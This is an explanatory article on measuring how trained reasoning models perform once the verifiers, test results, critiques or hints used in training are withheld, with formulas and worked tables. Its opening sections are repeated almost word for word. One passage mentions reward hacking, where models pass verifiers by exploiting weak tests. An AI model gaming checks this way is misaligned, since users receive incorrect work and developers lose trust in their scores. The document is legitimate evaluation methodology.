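# Testing trained reasoning models with their verifiers, tests or hints removed

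## What it means to withdraw feedback from a trained model

A feedback-removal test compares how well an AI model does with and without some form of help that it had during training. Suppose a developer trains a language model to write code in rounds. The model writes a program, a script runs it against a few tests, any failure messages go back into the conversation, and the model tries again. After thousands of problems, the model has become good at this. The developer then releases it to people who type a two-sentence description of the program they need and have no tests to run. The developer's scores were measured with test results in the model's input, which it won't have when these people use it.

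In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two models in much this way. Without test results, the smaller model was slightly worse at competition problems than before training, while the larger one was better. The loss is therefore possible but far from certain, so it is worth measuring before release.

A feedback channel is any source that gives a model information, while it works, about how well it is doing or how to do better. Examples are test results, hints, critiques and right-or-wrong verdicts.

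### Reasoning models and how they train

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on everything in its input so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working, often at great length, before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and it need not appear in the model's input at any point.

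In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the score comes from a check on correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave a fixed positive reward if the answer was verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The program or model that makes the check is called a verifier. For a maths problem with a known answer, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the model's final answer with the right one. For a program, the verifier usually runs a set of unit tests, each of which calls the program with a chosen input and checks the output. A unit test for a function that finds the median might pass it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 2.

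DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in full for a model called R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule checked the final answer in maths, and a compiler ran code against test cases that the developers had fixed in advance. (A second, smaller matter was a reward for laying the answer out properly, which I leave out of the arithmetic here.)

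## What it means to withdraw feedback from a trained model

A feedback-removal test compares how well an AI model does with and without a form of help it had during training. For example, a developer might train a language model to write code in rounds. The model writes a program, a script runs it against a few tests, any failure messages go back into the conversation, and the model tries again. After thousands of problems, the model has become good at this. The developer then releases it to people who type a two-sentence description of the program they need and have no tests to run. The developer measured the model's performance with test results in its input, but these users will use it without them.

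Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two models in a similar way in *RLEF*. Without test results, the smaller model was slightly worse at competition problems than before training, while the larger one was better. Training can therefore make a model worse when feedback is removed, but this is far from certain, so the effect is worth measuring before release.

A feedback channel is any source that gives the model information, while it works, about how well it is doing or how to do better. Examples include test results, hints, critiques and right-or-wrong verdicts.

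### Reasoning models and how they train

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on everything in its input so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working, often at great length, before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This score is called the reward signal, and it may never appear in the model's input.

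In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the reward comes from a check on correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, used a fixed positive reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. The program or model that makes the check is called a verifier. For a maths problem with a known answer, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare the model's final answer with the right one. For a program, the verifier usually runs a set of unit tests, each of which calls the program with a chosen input and checks the output. A unit test for a median function might pass it the list 3, 1, 2 and require a 2.

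DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model called R1-Zero was trained. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule checked final answers in maths, and a compiler ran code against predefined test cases. Each attempt scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, apart from a further reward for correct formatting. The algorithm then subtracted the average of the 16 scores from each score and divided the result by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

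When a problem is so hard that all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. One way round this is to add a hint, which is text in the model's input that helps it towards a solution. Hints vary a lot in how much of the solution they supply. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two for the same algebra problem. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, a strategy the model could have found by itself. The other supplies the factorisation, $x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$, which is the critical step. Either might let the model sometimes solve a problem it would otherwise always fail, but Xia and colleagues warn that training on successes that depend on a hint may teach the model to exploit the hint.

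Researchers usually report results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. The difference can be large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows three programming problems on which one attempt by its model passes the unit tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Given ten independent attempts, the 0.17 becomes about 0.84 and the 0.005 about 0.05. To estimate pass@k in practice, evaluators draw a larger number of samples n (the paper used 200), count the correct ones c, and work out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

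$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt, as a user with a verifier can. A user without one has no good way to choose among ten candidate programs, so pass@1 better describes what that user gets. Voting partly solves this problem when answers are short, but it is harder to apply to programs. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and voting among many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7% without a verifier.

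### Where feedback can act

Feedback can affect a model through the reward alone, through its input during training, or through its input after release. Which of these apply determines whether the model can come to depend on that feedback.

R1-Zero's test cases affected the model only through the reward. Each attempt was scored after it ended, and the score was used to update the weights, so no verdict ever appeared in the text the model was working from. *Le Critique* (2026) extends this separation by giving reference answers, grading rubrics or hidden facts about the environment to a value function, which predicts how much reward an attempt will earn and so makes the updates less noisy. The model being trained never receives that material as input. A great deal of information enters the weights this way, but the model gets the same kind of input from a training problem as from a user's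 problem, so an evaluator has nothing to remove from it.

A model trained this way can still have serious faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes solutions that pass the verifier without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This is a form of reward hacking, and it may seriously harm users. An evaluator finds it by writing better tests; withholding tests would reveal nothing, because the model never had them in its input.

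When the training input includes feedback (a critique or test result), training on revised answers raises $\pi(y \mid x, c)$, the probability of a good answer $y$ given both the problem $x$ and the feedback $c$. A user who sends only the problem gets answers from $\pi(y \mid x)$. Both distributions come from the same weights, so training on one often improves the other, but this isn't guaranteed. In coding, if the reward depends only on the final program, a careless first draft has little effect on the reward as long as the model can use the error message to fix it, but a user without tests receives the first draft.

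Reliance on feedback matters only if the released product will lack that feedback. Reliance on a test runner, for example, is harmless in a coding product that always has one. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, study a setting where feedback stays. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with a teacher model commenting on its errors, then evaluated it on other kinds of problem with a teacher still present. It averaged 38.9% over three benchmarks, compared with 31.9% for both the original model and a version trained on single attempts without a teacher. These are the right numbers for a product that will keep the teacher, and they show that a model never trained with feedback may make poor use of it. Training with a teacher also had no obvious drawback, since in a parallel experiment with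 a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, it improved first-attempt accuracy about as much as ordinary training did.

| In the input during training? | In the input after release? | Example | Dependence on seeing the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The test cases behind R1-Zero's reward | This training cannot have caused it |
| No | Yes | A model that trained on single attempts and now receives users' critiques | This training cannot have caused it, though the model may use critiques badly |
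| Yes | Yes | A coding product that keeps its test runner | Possible, but harmless while the channel stays |
| Yes | No | The coding model whose users have no tests | Possible, and users bear the cost |

A feedback-removal test is for feedback channels that were in the model's input during training and will be missing after release. If the same weights run both in an application that executes code and behind a plain chat window, the test matters for the chat window. Developers should also ask where their starting checkpoint came from, because if someone else trained it with hints, further reward-only training does not undo the effects of those hints.

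A model trained with feedback may or may not depend on it when tested without it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes an experiment in which the model received feedback prompts only during training, and its performance still improved.

### Critiques in training, none at test time

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which "text feedback is available during training but not at inference", when people use the model. During training the model answers a question, a judge writes a critique, and the model answers again with its first answer and the critique in its input. At test time it has only the question and one try. Song and colleagues give a practical reason for this: "users want good outputs on the first try". They also note that the restriction suits human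 critiques better than code execution, which is often still available at test time, while human critiques mostly are not.

The formal version uses two objectives. The multi-turn objective is the expected sum of rewards over all attempts in a conversation, and standard reinforcement learning can maximise it directly. The single-turn objective is the expected reward of one answer to the bare question. Users without a critic care about the single-turn objective, but maximising the multi-turn objective may not improve it much, because a model can earn reward by getting better at revising.

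In the Shortest Path puzzle, a model must find a route through a small grid with blocked cells. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, was trained on the puzzle with critiques written by a much larger model. It then solved 38.4% of puzzles on the first try and 83.6% after a critique. A copy trained on single attempts, without critiques, solved 38.5% on the first try. Training with critiques therefore produced a model that was very good at responding to critiques, but it gave no benefit to a user who had no critic.

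Part of the jump to 83.6% might have come from simply trying again, because the model had a second attempt as well as feedback. The pattern is also not universal, since the skill did carry over to first attempts on Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of ones and zeros. Training with critiques took first-try accuracy there to 95.0%, against 12.5% for training on single attempts.

Song and colleagues also show that ordinary training left some of the information in the Shortest Path critiques unused. First-try accuracy rose to 83.0% when they trained the model to produce its post-critique answer from the original question alone, and to 90.5% when they trained it to predict the critique itself. A poor unaided score after training with feedback is therefore partly due to the training method, which a developer may be able to fix.

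Other researchers describe the same difficulty in terms of "privileged information", which is available in training but not in use. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) study agents that book flights or plan trips by calling software tools. In training, the model's input can include a record of the tool calls that a stronger model made on the same task. They write that moving the resulting skill to a model that must act without the record "remains a fundamental challenge". *PG-SFT* (2026) collects several related recent findings, including that teachers with privileged information can suppress self-correction in the models that learn from them, and that more such information is not necessarily better.

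### The two questions

A feedback-removal test measures two separate things: how well the model performs under the conditions users will face, and whether it depends on the feedback. On Shortest Path, the model scores 38.4% under those conditions. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs that figure even if the model doesn't depend on feedback.

The other question is how training with the channel affected the model's unaided skill, which a single score can't show. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), a paper on training with partial hints, states the usual reasoning: if training amplified dependence on hints, models trained with fixed hints should perform worse once evaluators remove them. The same model's score with hints is a weak baseline for this test, because help tends to raise scores anyway. Before Song and colleagues did any training, their model already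 improved from 37.6% to 58.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems when given a critique and a second try. It is more informative to compare the trained model's unaided score with its unaided score before training, and with that of a model trained the same way but without the channel.

The two comparisons can support different conclusions. On Shortest Path, the learner improved from 3.4% to 38.4%, which is a large gain for anyone using it, but the developer would have reached the same score without any critiques.

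## Choosing the conditions and baselines

In a feedback-removal test, the condition without the feedback channel should match the feedback available when people use the product. Designing it therefore starts with listing what feedback users will supply, how much of it, and whether it will arrive while the model can still use it.

Many users supply no tests or hints, so the right condition for them is the request alone, with one attempt. Some programmers will have their own tests, though probably fewer than the training tasks had. If the model was trained with thirty tests per problem and full failure messages, and a typical customer has two tests, an evaluator should run it with two tests as well as with none.

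Feedback can also arrive after the work is done. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) studies customer-service agents whose weights stay fixed after release. The agents handle simulated banking conversations and get feedback only after a conversation ends. This feedback takes one of two forms. The simpler form is a single bit, right or wrong, which in a real bank might come from a customer confirming that the problem is solved or a reviewer signing off. The richer form adds the correct sequence of actions after a failure, much as a resolved ticket or an expert's review would.

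Neither grade can improve the conversation that produced it. If the product keeps no memory between conversations, a user who reports the outcome afterwards gets the same model as a user who reports nothing. The evaluator can therefore test for both users with the channel fully removed.

If a product has a memory, testing it with one filled over several weeks would overstate what a new customer gets. Tablan and colleagues gave their agents a store of written lessons and ran 97 tasks four times each. Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% when it learned from the one-bit verdict, and 17.0% when it also learned from corrections. A new customer gets something like the first pass, before the model could learn from its own failure at the same task. On that pass the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, which is too close to tell them apart.

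The version without memory could still search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, because a real agent would have them. If the experiment had removed both the document search and the lessons, nobody could have told which one mattered. The benchmark generated the feedback, so it was always prompt and correct. Tablan and colleagues note that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, so a bank would probably see smaller gains.

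### Four scores and a control

To find out whether training made the model dependent on feedback, an evaluator needs at least four scores. These come from testing the starting model (the checkpoint where the training under study began) and the trained model, each with and without the feedback channel. A fifth score comes from a matched control, which is a model trained from the same start, on the same tasks and with the same compute, but without the feedback channel in its input.

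| | With the channel | Without the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $S_1$ | $S_0$ |
| Trained model | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Matched control | not needed | $C_0$ |

Four quantities follow from these scores:

$$\text{removal gap} = T_1 - T_0$$

$$\text{added dependence} = (T_1 - T_0) - (S_1 - S_0)$$

$$\text{fall below the start} = S_0 - T_0$$

$$\text{forgone gain} = C_0 - T_0$$

Every model has a removal gap, and the starting model's is $S_1 - S_0$. A positive fall below the start may indicate capability loss, meaning that the trained model no longer has a skill the starting model had without feedback.

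In an invented example, the starting model solves 50% of a set of problems with test results and 40% without. After training, the model solves 80% with test results and 45% without, while the matched control solves 58% without. The removal gap has grown from 10 points to 35, so the added dependence is 25 points. Without test results, the trained model still solves 5 points more than the starting model. But it solves 13 points fewer than the control, which is the forgone gain, so a user without tests would have been better off with the control.

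If the 45 were 32, the removal gap would be 48, the added dependence 38 and the forgone gain 26, and the trained model would score 8 points lower without tests than it did before training. This could be capability loss, but the model may still have the skill and write rough first drafts because training allowed a second round. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments.

"Dependence" can sound worse than it is. The formula for added dependence can be rearranged as

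$$(T_1 - S_1) - (T_0 - S_0),$$

which is the improvement with the channel minus the improvement without it. In the first version of the example this is 30 minus 5. A model that became much better at using test results, and slightly better without them, has a large added dependence and has lost nothing. Whether its users lost anything is a question for the matched control.

The control is the most expensive part because it requires a second training run. Outside evaluators usually can't do that run, and may not even have the starting model. If they have the starting model but no control, they can report everything except the forgone gain. They can report only the removal gap if all they have is the trained model.

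### The design on published numbers

The experiments by Song and colleagues on training with critiques come close to the full design, and the copy of the model they trained on single attempts serves as the control. The table applies the formulas to their scores, in percentages and percentage points. "With" means a second answer after a critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model reads statements from several characters and must work out who is lying. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

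| Task | Start, with / without | Trained, with / without | Control, without | Removal gap | Added dependence | Forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 11.9 / 5.8 | 63.6 / 35.2 | 37.3 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 2.1 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 / 3.4 | 83.6 / 38.4 | 38.5 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0.1 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 / 0.1 | 97.8 / 95.0 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −82.5 |
| MATH500 | 58.3 / 37.6 | 69.2 / 52.3 | 52.6 | 16.9 | −3.8 | 0.3 |

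Performance did not fall below its starting level on any task. Shortest Path has the largest added dependence and almost no forgone gain. On MATH500, the starting model already had a removal gap of 20.7 points, so the trained model's gap of 16.9 points should not be attributed to training. On Binary Matrix, the skill carried over to first attempts, and the forgone gain is very negative.

The match to the design is imperfect. The "with" scores include an extra attempt, and the control's compute may differ because its training conversations contained one answer, while a conversation with a critique can contain two.

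A control also has to isolate the use of the verifier that is being tested. Researchers can use a verifier to select training examples, or to give a model feedback on its errors while it revises an answer. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, write that these "need separate comparisons", since a gain from one is no evidence that the other helps. Their tasks give a model a small logical theory, built from a biology database, and ask it to repair the theory when an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions. A program then computes what follows from the repair.

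Two studies are still at the planning stage. The first would train copies of a model on the same revision problems, some with solutions that the verifier accepted and others with well-formed solutions that it rejected. In the second, a model would make a proposal and revise it once, with or without the verifier's account of the consequences. Nobody has yet measured the effect of either difference.

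The second study would run on the untrained model and three copies trained with verified solutions, filling all four cells of the two-by-two table. Those copies will have learned from checked examples without seeing feedback in their input. Any added dependence would therefore be evidence that learning from checked examples changes how much a model gains from feedback, not that training with feedback makes a model need it.

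### Why the removal gap alone proves little

Useful information helps any model that can use it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 existing models writing tasks with strict rules. In one set, each text had to have an exact number of words and include certain words or phrases. After each draft, a program reported every remaining error, including how many words to add or cut, and the model could revise up to eight times.

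OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length rules in 5.2% of first drafts and 99.6% of cases by the end. Claude Opus 5 went from 7.3% to 99.0%. Both removal gaps exceed 90 points, though the experiment involved no training. An exact word count is very hard to hit in one attempt and much easier when a program counts the words.

The same model can have a small gap on a different task. When the rules instead combined a required number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 96.5% of first drafts and 100% after revision. This 3.5-point gap was the largest possible given the first-draft score.

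A small gap can also mean that a model can't use the feedback, not that it does well without it. On the exact-length tasks, Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, rose only from 0.2% to 1.5%. Models with similar first drafts can also differ greatly at revising. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.5% to 79.4%, while Qwen3 14B rose from 2.3% to 15.6%. When Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models identical first drafts to revise, Llama still finished 42.5 to 77.1 points ahead of the others. Skill at using feedback is therefore partly separate from skill at the first attempt, and a removal gap reflects both.

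The number of revision rounds also affects the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on exact length was about 27 points with one revision, 91 with four and 94 with eight. An evaluator should choose the number of rounds before seeing any scores, preferably the number that the training or the product allows, and use the same number for the starting model.

### Percentage points near the ceiling

Suppose removing feedback lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 40%. Both lose 10 points, but the first model's error rate doubles, from 10% to 20%, while the second's rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60%.

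Log-odds capture this difference. For a success rate $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In log-odds, a model that falls from 90% to 80% drops from 2.20 to 1.39, a loss of about 0.81. A model that falls from 50% to 40% drops from 0 to −0.41, so the first model loses twice as much on this scale. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures how often models take unsanctioned actions, prefers odds for a similar reason. Changes from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is far larger in relative terms.

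The choice of scale especially affects added dependence, because it subtracts a gap at one level of performance from a gap at another. The choice can even change the sign, so someone could pick the scale that gives the conclusion they want. In another invented case, a starting model scores 60% with feedback and 40% without, and the trained model scores 95% and 80%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15, so added dependence is −5 points. In log-odds, the gap grows from 0.81 to 1.56, so added dependence is +0.75.

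In real data, switching from percentage points to log-odds often changes the size of the difference between the two models' gaps but not its sign. In Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves scores, the trained model's gap is 4.7 times the starting model's in percentage points but only 1.5 times in log-odds.

It is sensible to compute the difference in both points and log-odds. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) does this for a similar difference between differences in a study of how much of a benchmark gain carries over to real data. The estimate was 35.59 points, 1.676 in log-odds, and 0.328 on a third scale, the fraction of remaining errors that a model removes. It was positive on every scale in all eight training runs. The share of the gain that failed to carry over, a ratio computed from the same data, was less stable across scales, at 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0%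 in error reduction. If added dependence has the same sign in points and log-odds, an evaluator can report that sign with some confidence. If the signs differ, the evaluator should report both numbers and draw no conclusion about dependence. Points are still the better unit for telling users what to expect.

Ceiling effects can still distort estimates made in log-odds. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses log-odds to test whether the advantage of widely used languages in mathematics problems changes with model size, but a quarter of its combinations of model and language scored above 90%. The effect remained when the analysis was repeated with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, though roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate appeared to come from the ceiling. Log-odds are also very unreliable for scores near zero, because they are computed from so few successes.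 Song and colleagues' starting model, for example, solved only 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles.

Choosing tasks on which scores can still rise or fall is better than correcting afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all 336 of Cooper and colleagues' released tasks under both styles of prompt, so their scores could not show any difference between the prompts. For the planned training study, Cooper and colleagues will first check that the untrained models still make real errors, at a rate of at least five percentage points and across at least ten families of problem. They will not run the training comparison if the models already solve the tasks.

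### Equal attempts and equal tokens

In most feedback loops, the model answers, reads feedback and answers again. It therefore makes more attempts and writes more text than it would without feedback, and either can raise accuracy by itself. *DENSE* (2026), which tests agents over a first attempt and three more with feedback, cautions that without a control in which agents simply retry, the agents' improvement over their first attempt can't all be credited to feedback.

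*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares methods fairly by matching the number of tokens they use. One worked answer might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism might take 1,600. Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers to each question, drew random groups of different sizes from them, and took the most common answer in each group. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei then compares each more elaborate method with the point on the curve that uses the same number of tokens.

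In 36 comparisons on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method reliably beat repeated sampling with equal compute, and in ten the method was reliably worse. The self-criticism methods had no outside information, so we can infer little from this result about the value of a test runner. It does show that much of an apparent benefit can come from generating extra text.

Outside feedback can also improve scores over a control matched for token use. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), language models proposed patterns meant to explain the two games, and in some runs they received the test results for each proposal. At about equal token use, three of four models scored higher with feedback than with independent proposals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. The cut-off for each control was set from token counts alone, before any scoring, so nobody could choose it to make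 the results look better.

A removal test needs two "without" arms if the developer wants to know both what a user gets and how much the feedback helps. The first arm gives the model one attempt at the bare request, which measures what a user gets. The second gives it as many attempts and about as many tokens as the "with" arm, which isolates the effect of the feedback. The second arm can be built in more than one way, and the choice can determine the result.

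İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, compared five versions of a retry on programming tasks, using very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). The comparison covered 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each version got four new attempts. The "facts" in the table are up to six failed tests with their inputs and outputs.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
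|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the facts | 26 |
| The facts only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic statements | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

With equal numbers of attempts, real feedback more than triples the number of problems solved compared with a retry that shows only the failed program, but adds nothing compared with starting afresh. Both comparisons are valid, but reporting only one would mislead readers. Showing the failed program alone seems to have hurt these models' performance, and the facts in the feedback made up for that. Larger models may well behave differently.

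The arms had the same number of attempts, but prompts with the failed program and the facts averaged about 1,480 characters, compared with about 410 for the bare task. Evaluators can rarely match arms exactly on every measure, so they should report which quantities they matched and give actual token counts for the rest.

### The same scorer and the same stopping rule

Both arms need the same final scorer, which should use checks the model never saw. İşcan counted a case as solved only if a single program passed both the public tests and a second, hidden set. Fresh attempts would have led by 42 cases to 35 on the public tests alone, but the two arms tied at 26 when the hidden tests were included.

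The stopping rule needs equal care because it can reintroduce the verifier. If the arm with tests stops as soon as they pass, the tests determine which answer is final. An arm without tests has to submit its last answer or choose one by vote. Mirzaei notes an earlier finding that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. A model could then appear to respond well to feedback only because the loop stopped before it could revise a correct answer.

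An evaluator can avoid this by running both arms for a fixed number of rounds and submitting the last answer. If the product stops when tests pass, the evaluator should keep that rule in the "with" arm and describe the gap as the combined value of feedback and stopping.

### Sham feedback

Feedback adds information to a prompt, but it also changes the prompt's length and layout and usually comes with an instruction to try again. Sham feedback has the same form but carries no information about the task, like a placebo in a drug trial. Comparing it with real feedback separates the effect of the information from the effects of the other changes.

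The fourth row of İşcan's table is a sham condition. The model saw the same failed program, instruction and template, with the same number of bullet points, but the bullets were generic statements about what a program should do. They contained no function names, expected values or task identifiers, and an automated check searched every prompt for forbidden words.

The sham condition measures how much of the benefit of feedback comes from its form. Real facts with the program solved 18 more cases than the program alone (26 against 8). The sham solved 3 more (11 against 8), so the form of the feedback doesn't explain the other 15. İşcan cautions that the wording and exact length were not identical, and that the difference changed direction in a separate sample of 60 cases.

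In a removal test, the sham is a third condition for the trained model. The invented model scores 80% with test results and 45% without. If it scores 47% with sham results, nearly all of the gap comes from the information in the tests. If it scores 70%, most of the gap comes from the layout, the instruction or the extra attempt, and the developer could give users much of the benefit by adding a second round to the product without any tests.

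Good sham feedback is hard to write. A false "all tests passed" misleads the model, so it measures trust in wrong feedback. A message that looks nothing like the training feedback may confuse the model for reasons unrelated to its dependence on feedback. Random test results and uninformative verdicts also have problems.

Developers can use a sham in training too. In *Form, Not Content?*, a follow-up on similarly small models, İşcan (2026) trained one set of added weights on real records of errors and another on records matched to the wrong tasks. Training on real errors had to beat no intervention first, and then the sham. It failed the first comparison, because the version trained on real errors and the untouched model each solved 8 cases. The sham version solved 10. These counts are small and based only on public tests, and İşcan does not treat them as proof that the versions are equivalent.

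The same idea could improve a matched control. An ordinary control differs from the trained model in prompt length and number of turns as well as in feedback. A second control trained with sham feedback would match the trained model's prompt length and number of turns, so any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to the information in the real feedback. This would require a third training run, which few developers are likely to pay for.

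### Checking that the channel is off, and on

Feedback can leak into the condition meant to exclude it. A transcript may still contain an old error message, a system prompt may list the expected outputs, or a memory may hold lessons from earlier runs. Evaluators should inspect the complete input the model receives, because the template doesn't show what was filled in. They can easily copy İşcan's search for forbidden words. *DENSE* similarly strips out feedback from earlier rounds before building new feedback from a transcript. Cooper and colleagues plan to check for subtler leaks, such as an option order that gives away the answer.

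The opposite failure, in which the feedback arm receives no feedback, is easier to miss. Mirzaei ran Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds a fault. The smallest model judged itself correct on every question, so it never retried, and the test measured only its first answers. Feedback can also go missing unnoticed if the test runner crashes or the critic returns blank text. The trained model would then show almost no removal gap, and the developer might release it as independent of feedback. Counting the feedback messages that reached the model in each arm would catch this. The count should be zero without the channel and close to the number of rounds with it.

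## Removing hints and worked solutions

Developers add hints to training mainly so that the model can learn from problems it would otherwise always fail. In group-based reinforcement learning, such as R1-Zero's, attempts that all get the same score, right or wrong, give no gradient (no direction in which to change the weights). For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

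$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts and $p = 0.01$, the chance of a mixed group is about 0.08, so the model learns from the problem roughly one time in thirteen. If a hint raises $p$ to 0.3, the chance rises to 0.94. A hint that raises $p$ to 0.99 doesn't help, because $p$ and $1 - p$ give the same chance, so it is again 0.08.

The number of problems that need hints depends on the model. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, never solved 40.2% of its training problems during ordinary training. Hints reduced this to 30.0%. Without hints, Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, failed to solve only 1.3% of the same problems.

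Many methods give hints only after a whole group of attempts has failed, so the model sees hints on its hardest problems and trains on the rest without them. A removal test on easy problems could therefore miss a dependence on hints. Evaluators should include problems hard enough to have triggered hints in training.

### Kinds of hint and how to remove them

The table shows four kinds of hint for an example problem from Liao and colleagues: find the sum of all number bases $b > 9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$.

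| Kind of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Rewrite both numerals as ordinary expressions in $b$ |
| Partial solution | $17_b = b+7$ and $97_b = 9b+7$, so $b+7$ must divide $9b+7$ |
| Key step | $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, so $b+7$ must divide 56 |
| Teacher's reasoning | A stronger model's full working, perhaps including the answer, 70 |

Strategy hints and key steps are usually next to the problem in the prompt, where an evaluator can delete them. A partial solution often comes with an instruction to build on it, and the evaluator has to delete that too. A teacher's reasoning is easier to miss, because some of it may be in the model's own turn. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) put about half of each teacher's reasoning in the prompt for one task and the rest at the start of the model's response, so searching only the user's message would have missed the second half.

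Evaluators also need to remove the wording that introduces a hint. Liao and colleagues introduced theirs with "Here is a hint to help you:". *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) put the hint on a separate "Hint:" line before the question and omitted the whole line from its evaluation prompt. If an evaluator deletes the hint but leaves its label, the model gets a prompt that never appeared in training and that no user would send.

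The way a hint is introduced can affect what the model learns. Xia and colleagues added hints after the question without introducing them, because they had noticed that announcing them led the model to write phrases like "Given the hint, ...". A solution that refers to a hint makes little sense without one, so training on it is less likely to help the model when it sees only the question.

Another option is a sham hint, such as a true but irrelevant remark. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) applies this idea to a small network that learns to multiply 12 of its 25 inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Another 11 inputs supply hints during training. At evaluation, these 11 contain random noise, so the network's input stays the same size but includes no useful hint.

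Hints can reappear in a model's output even when the prompt contains none. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) fine-tuned models on reasoning that contained a tutor's hints. Models trained on more hints wrote more hints to themselves at evaluation and repeated themselves more. An evaluator should leave these self-written hints in, since users will get them too, but should count them and check for answers that never finish.

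### Removing a hint in steps

Comparing full hints with no hints can't show how much of a hint the model needs, so an evaluator can also test amounts in between. Worked solutions are easy to shorten. The training method in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) cuts each reference solution into equal segments. It reveals one more segment after a round in which every attempt failed, and hides one after a round with any success. An evaluator can use similar segments with the model's weights fixed, showing 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of each solution. Strategy hints can't be cut by length as easily, but an evaluator can write them at several levels of detail.

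The starting model needs to be tested the same way, because seeing more of the solution usually helps any model. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), average reward on hard mathematics problems rose from 0.091 with no solution text to 0.790 with the longest solution prefix, with the same model weights.

Suppose an evaluator gets these invented success rates, in percent:

| Share of the solution shown | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | None |
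|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80 | 62 | 45 | 28 | 12 |
| Trained model | 96 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 40 |

The starting model loses 16 to 18 points at each step. The trained model loses 14 points over the first three steps combined, then 42 at the last, which removes the first quarter of the solution. The removal gap compares only the full solution with no solution, so it misses the trained model's heavy reliance on that quarter. The gap falls from 68 points before training to 56 after, making the added dependence −12 points.

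The first quarter may help because it shows which approach to take, a choice the model rarely had to make in training. The model might also be responding to the presence of a hint, whatever its content. If the model were given a sham hint, a score near 80% would suggest that the presence of a hint is enough, while a score near 40% would suggest that the content matters.

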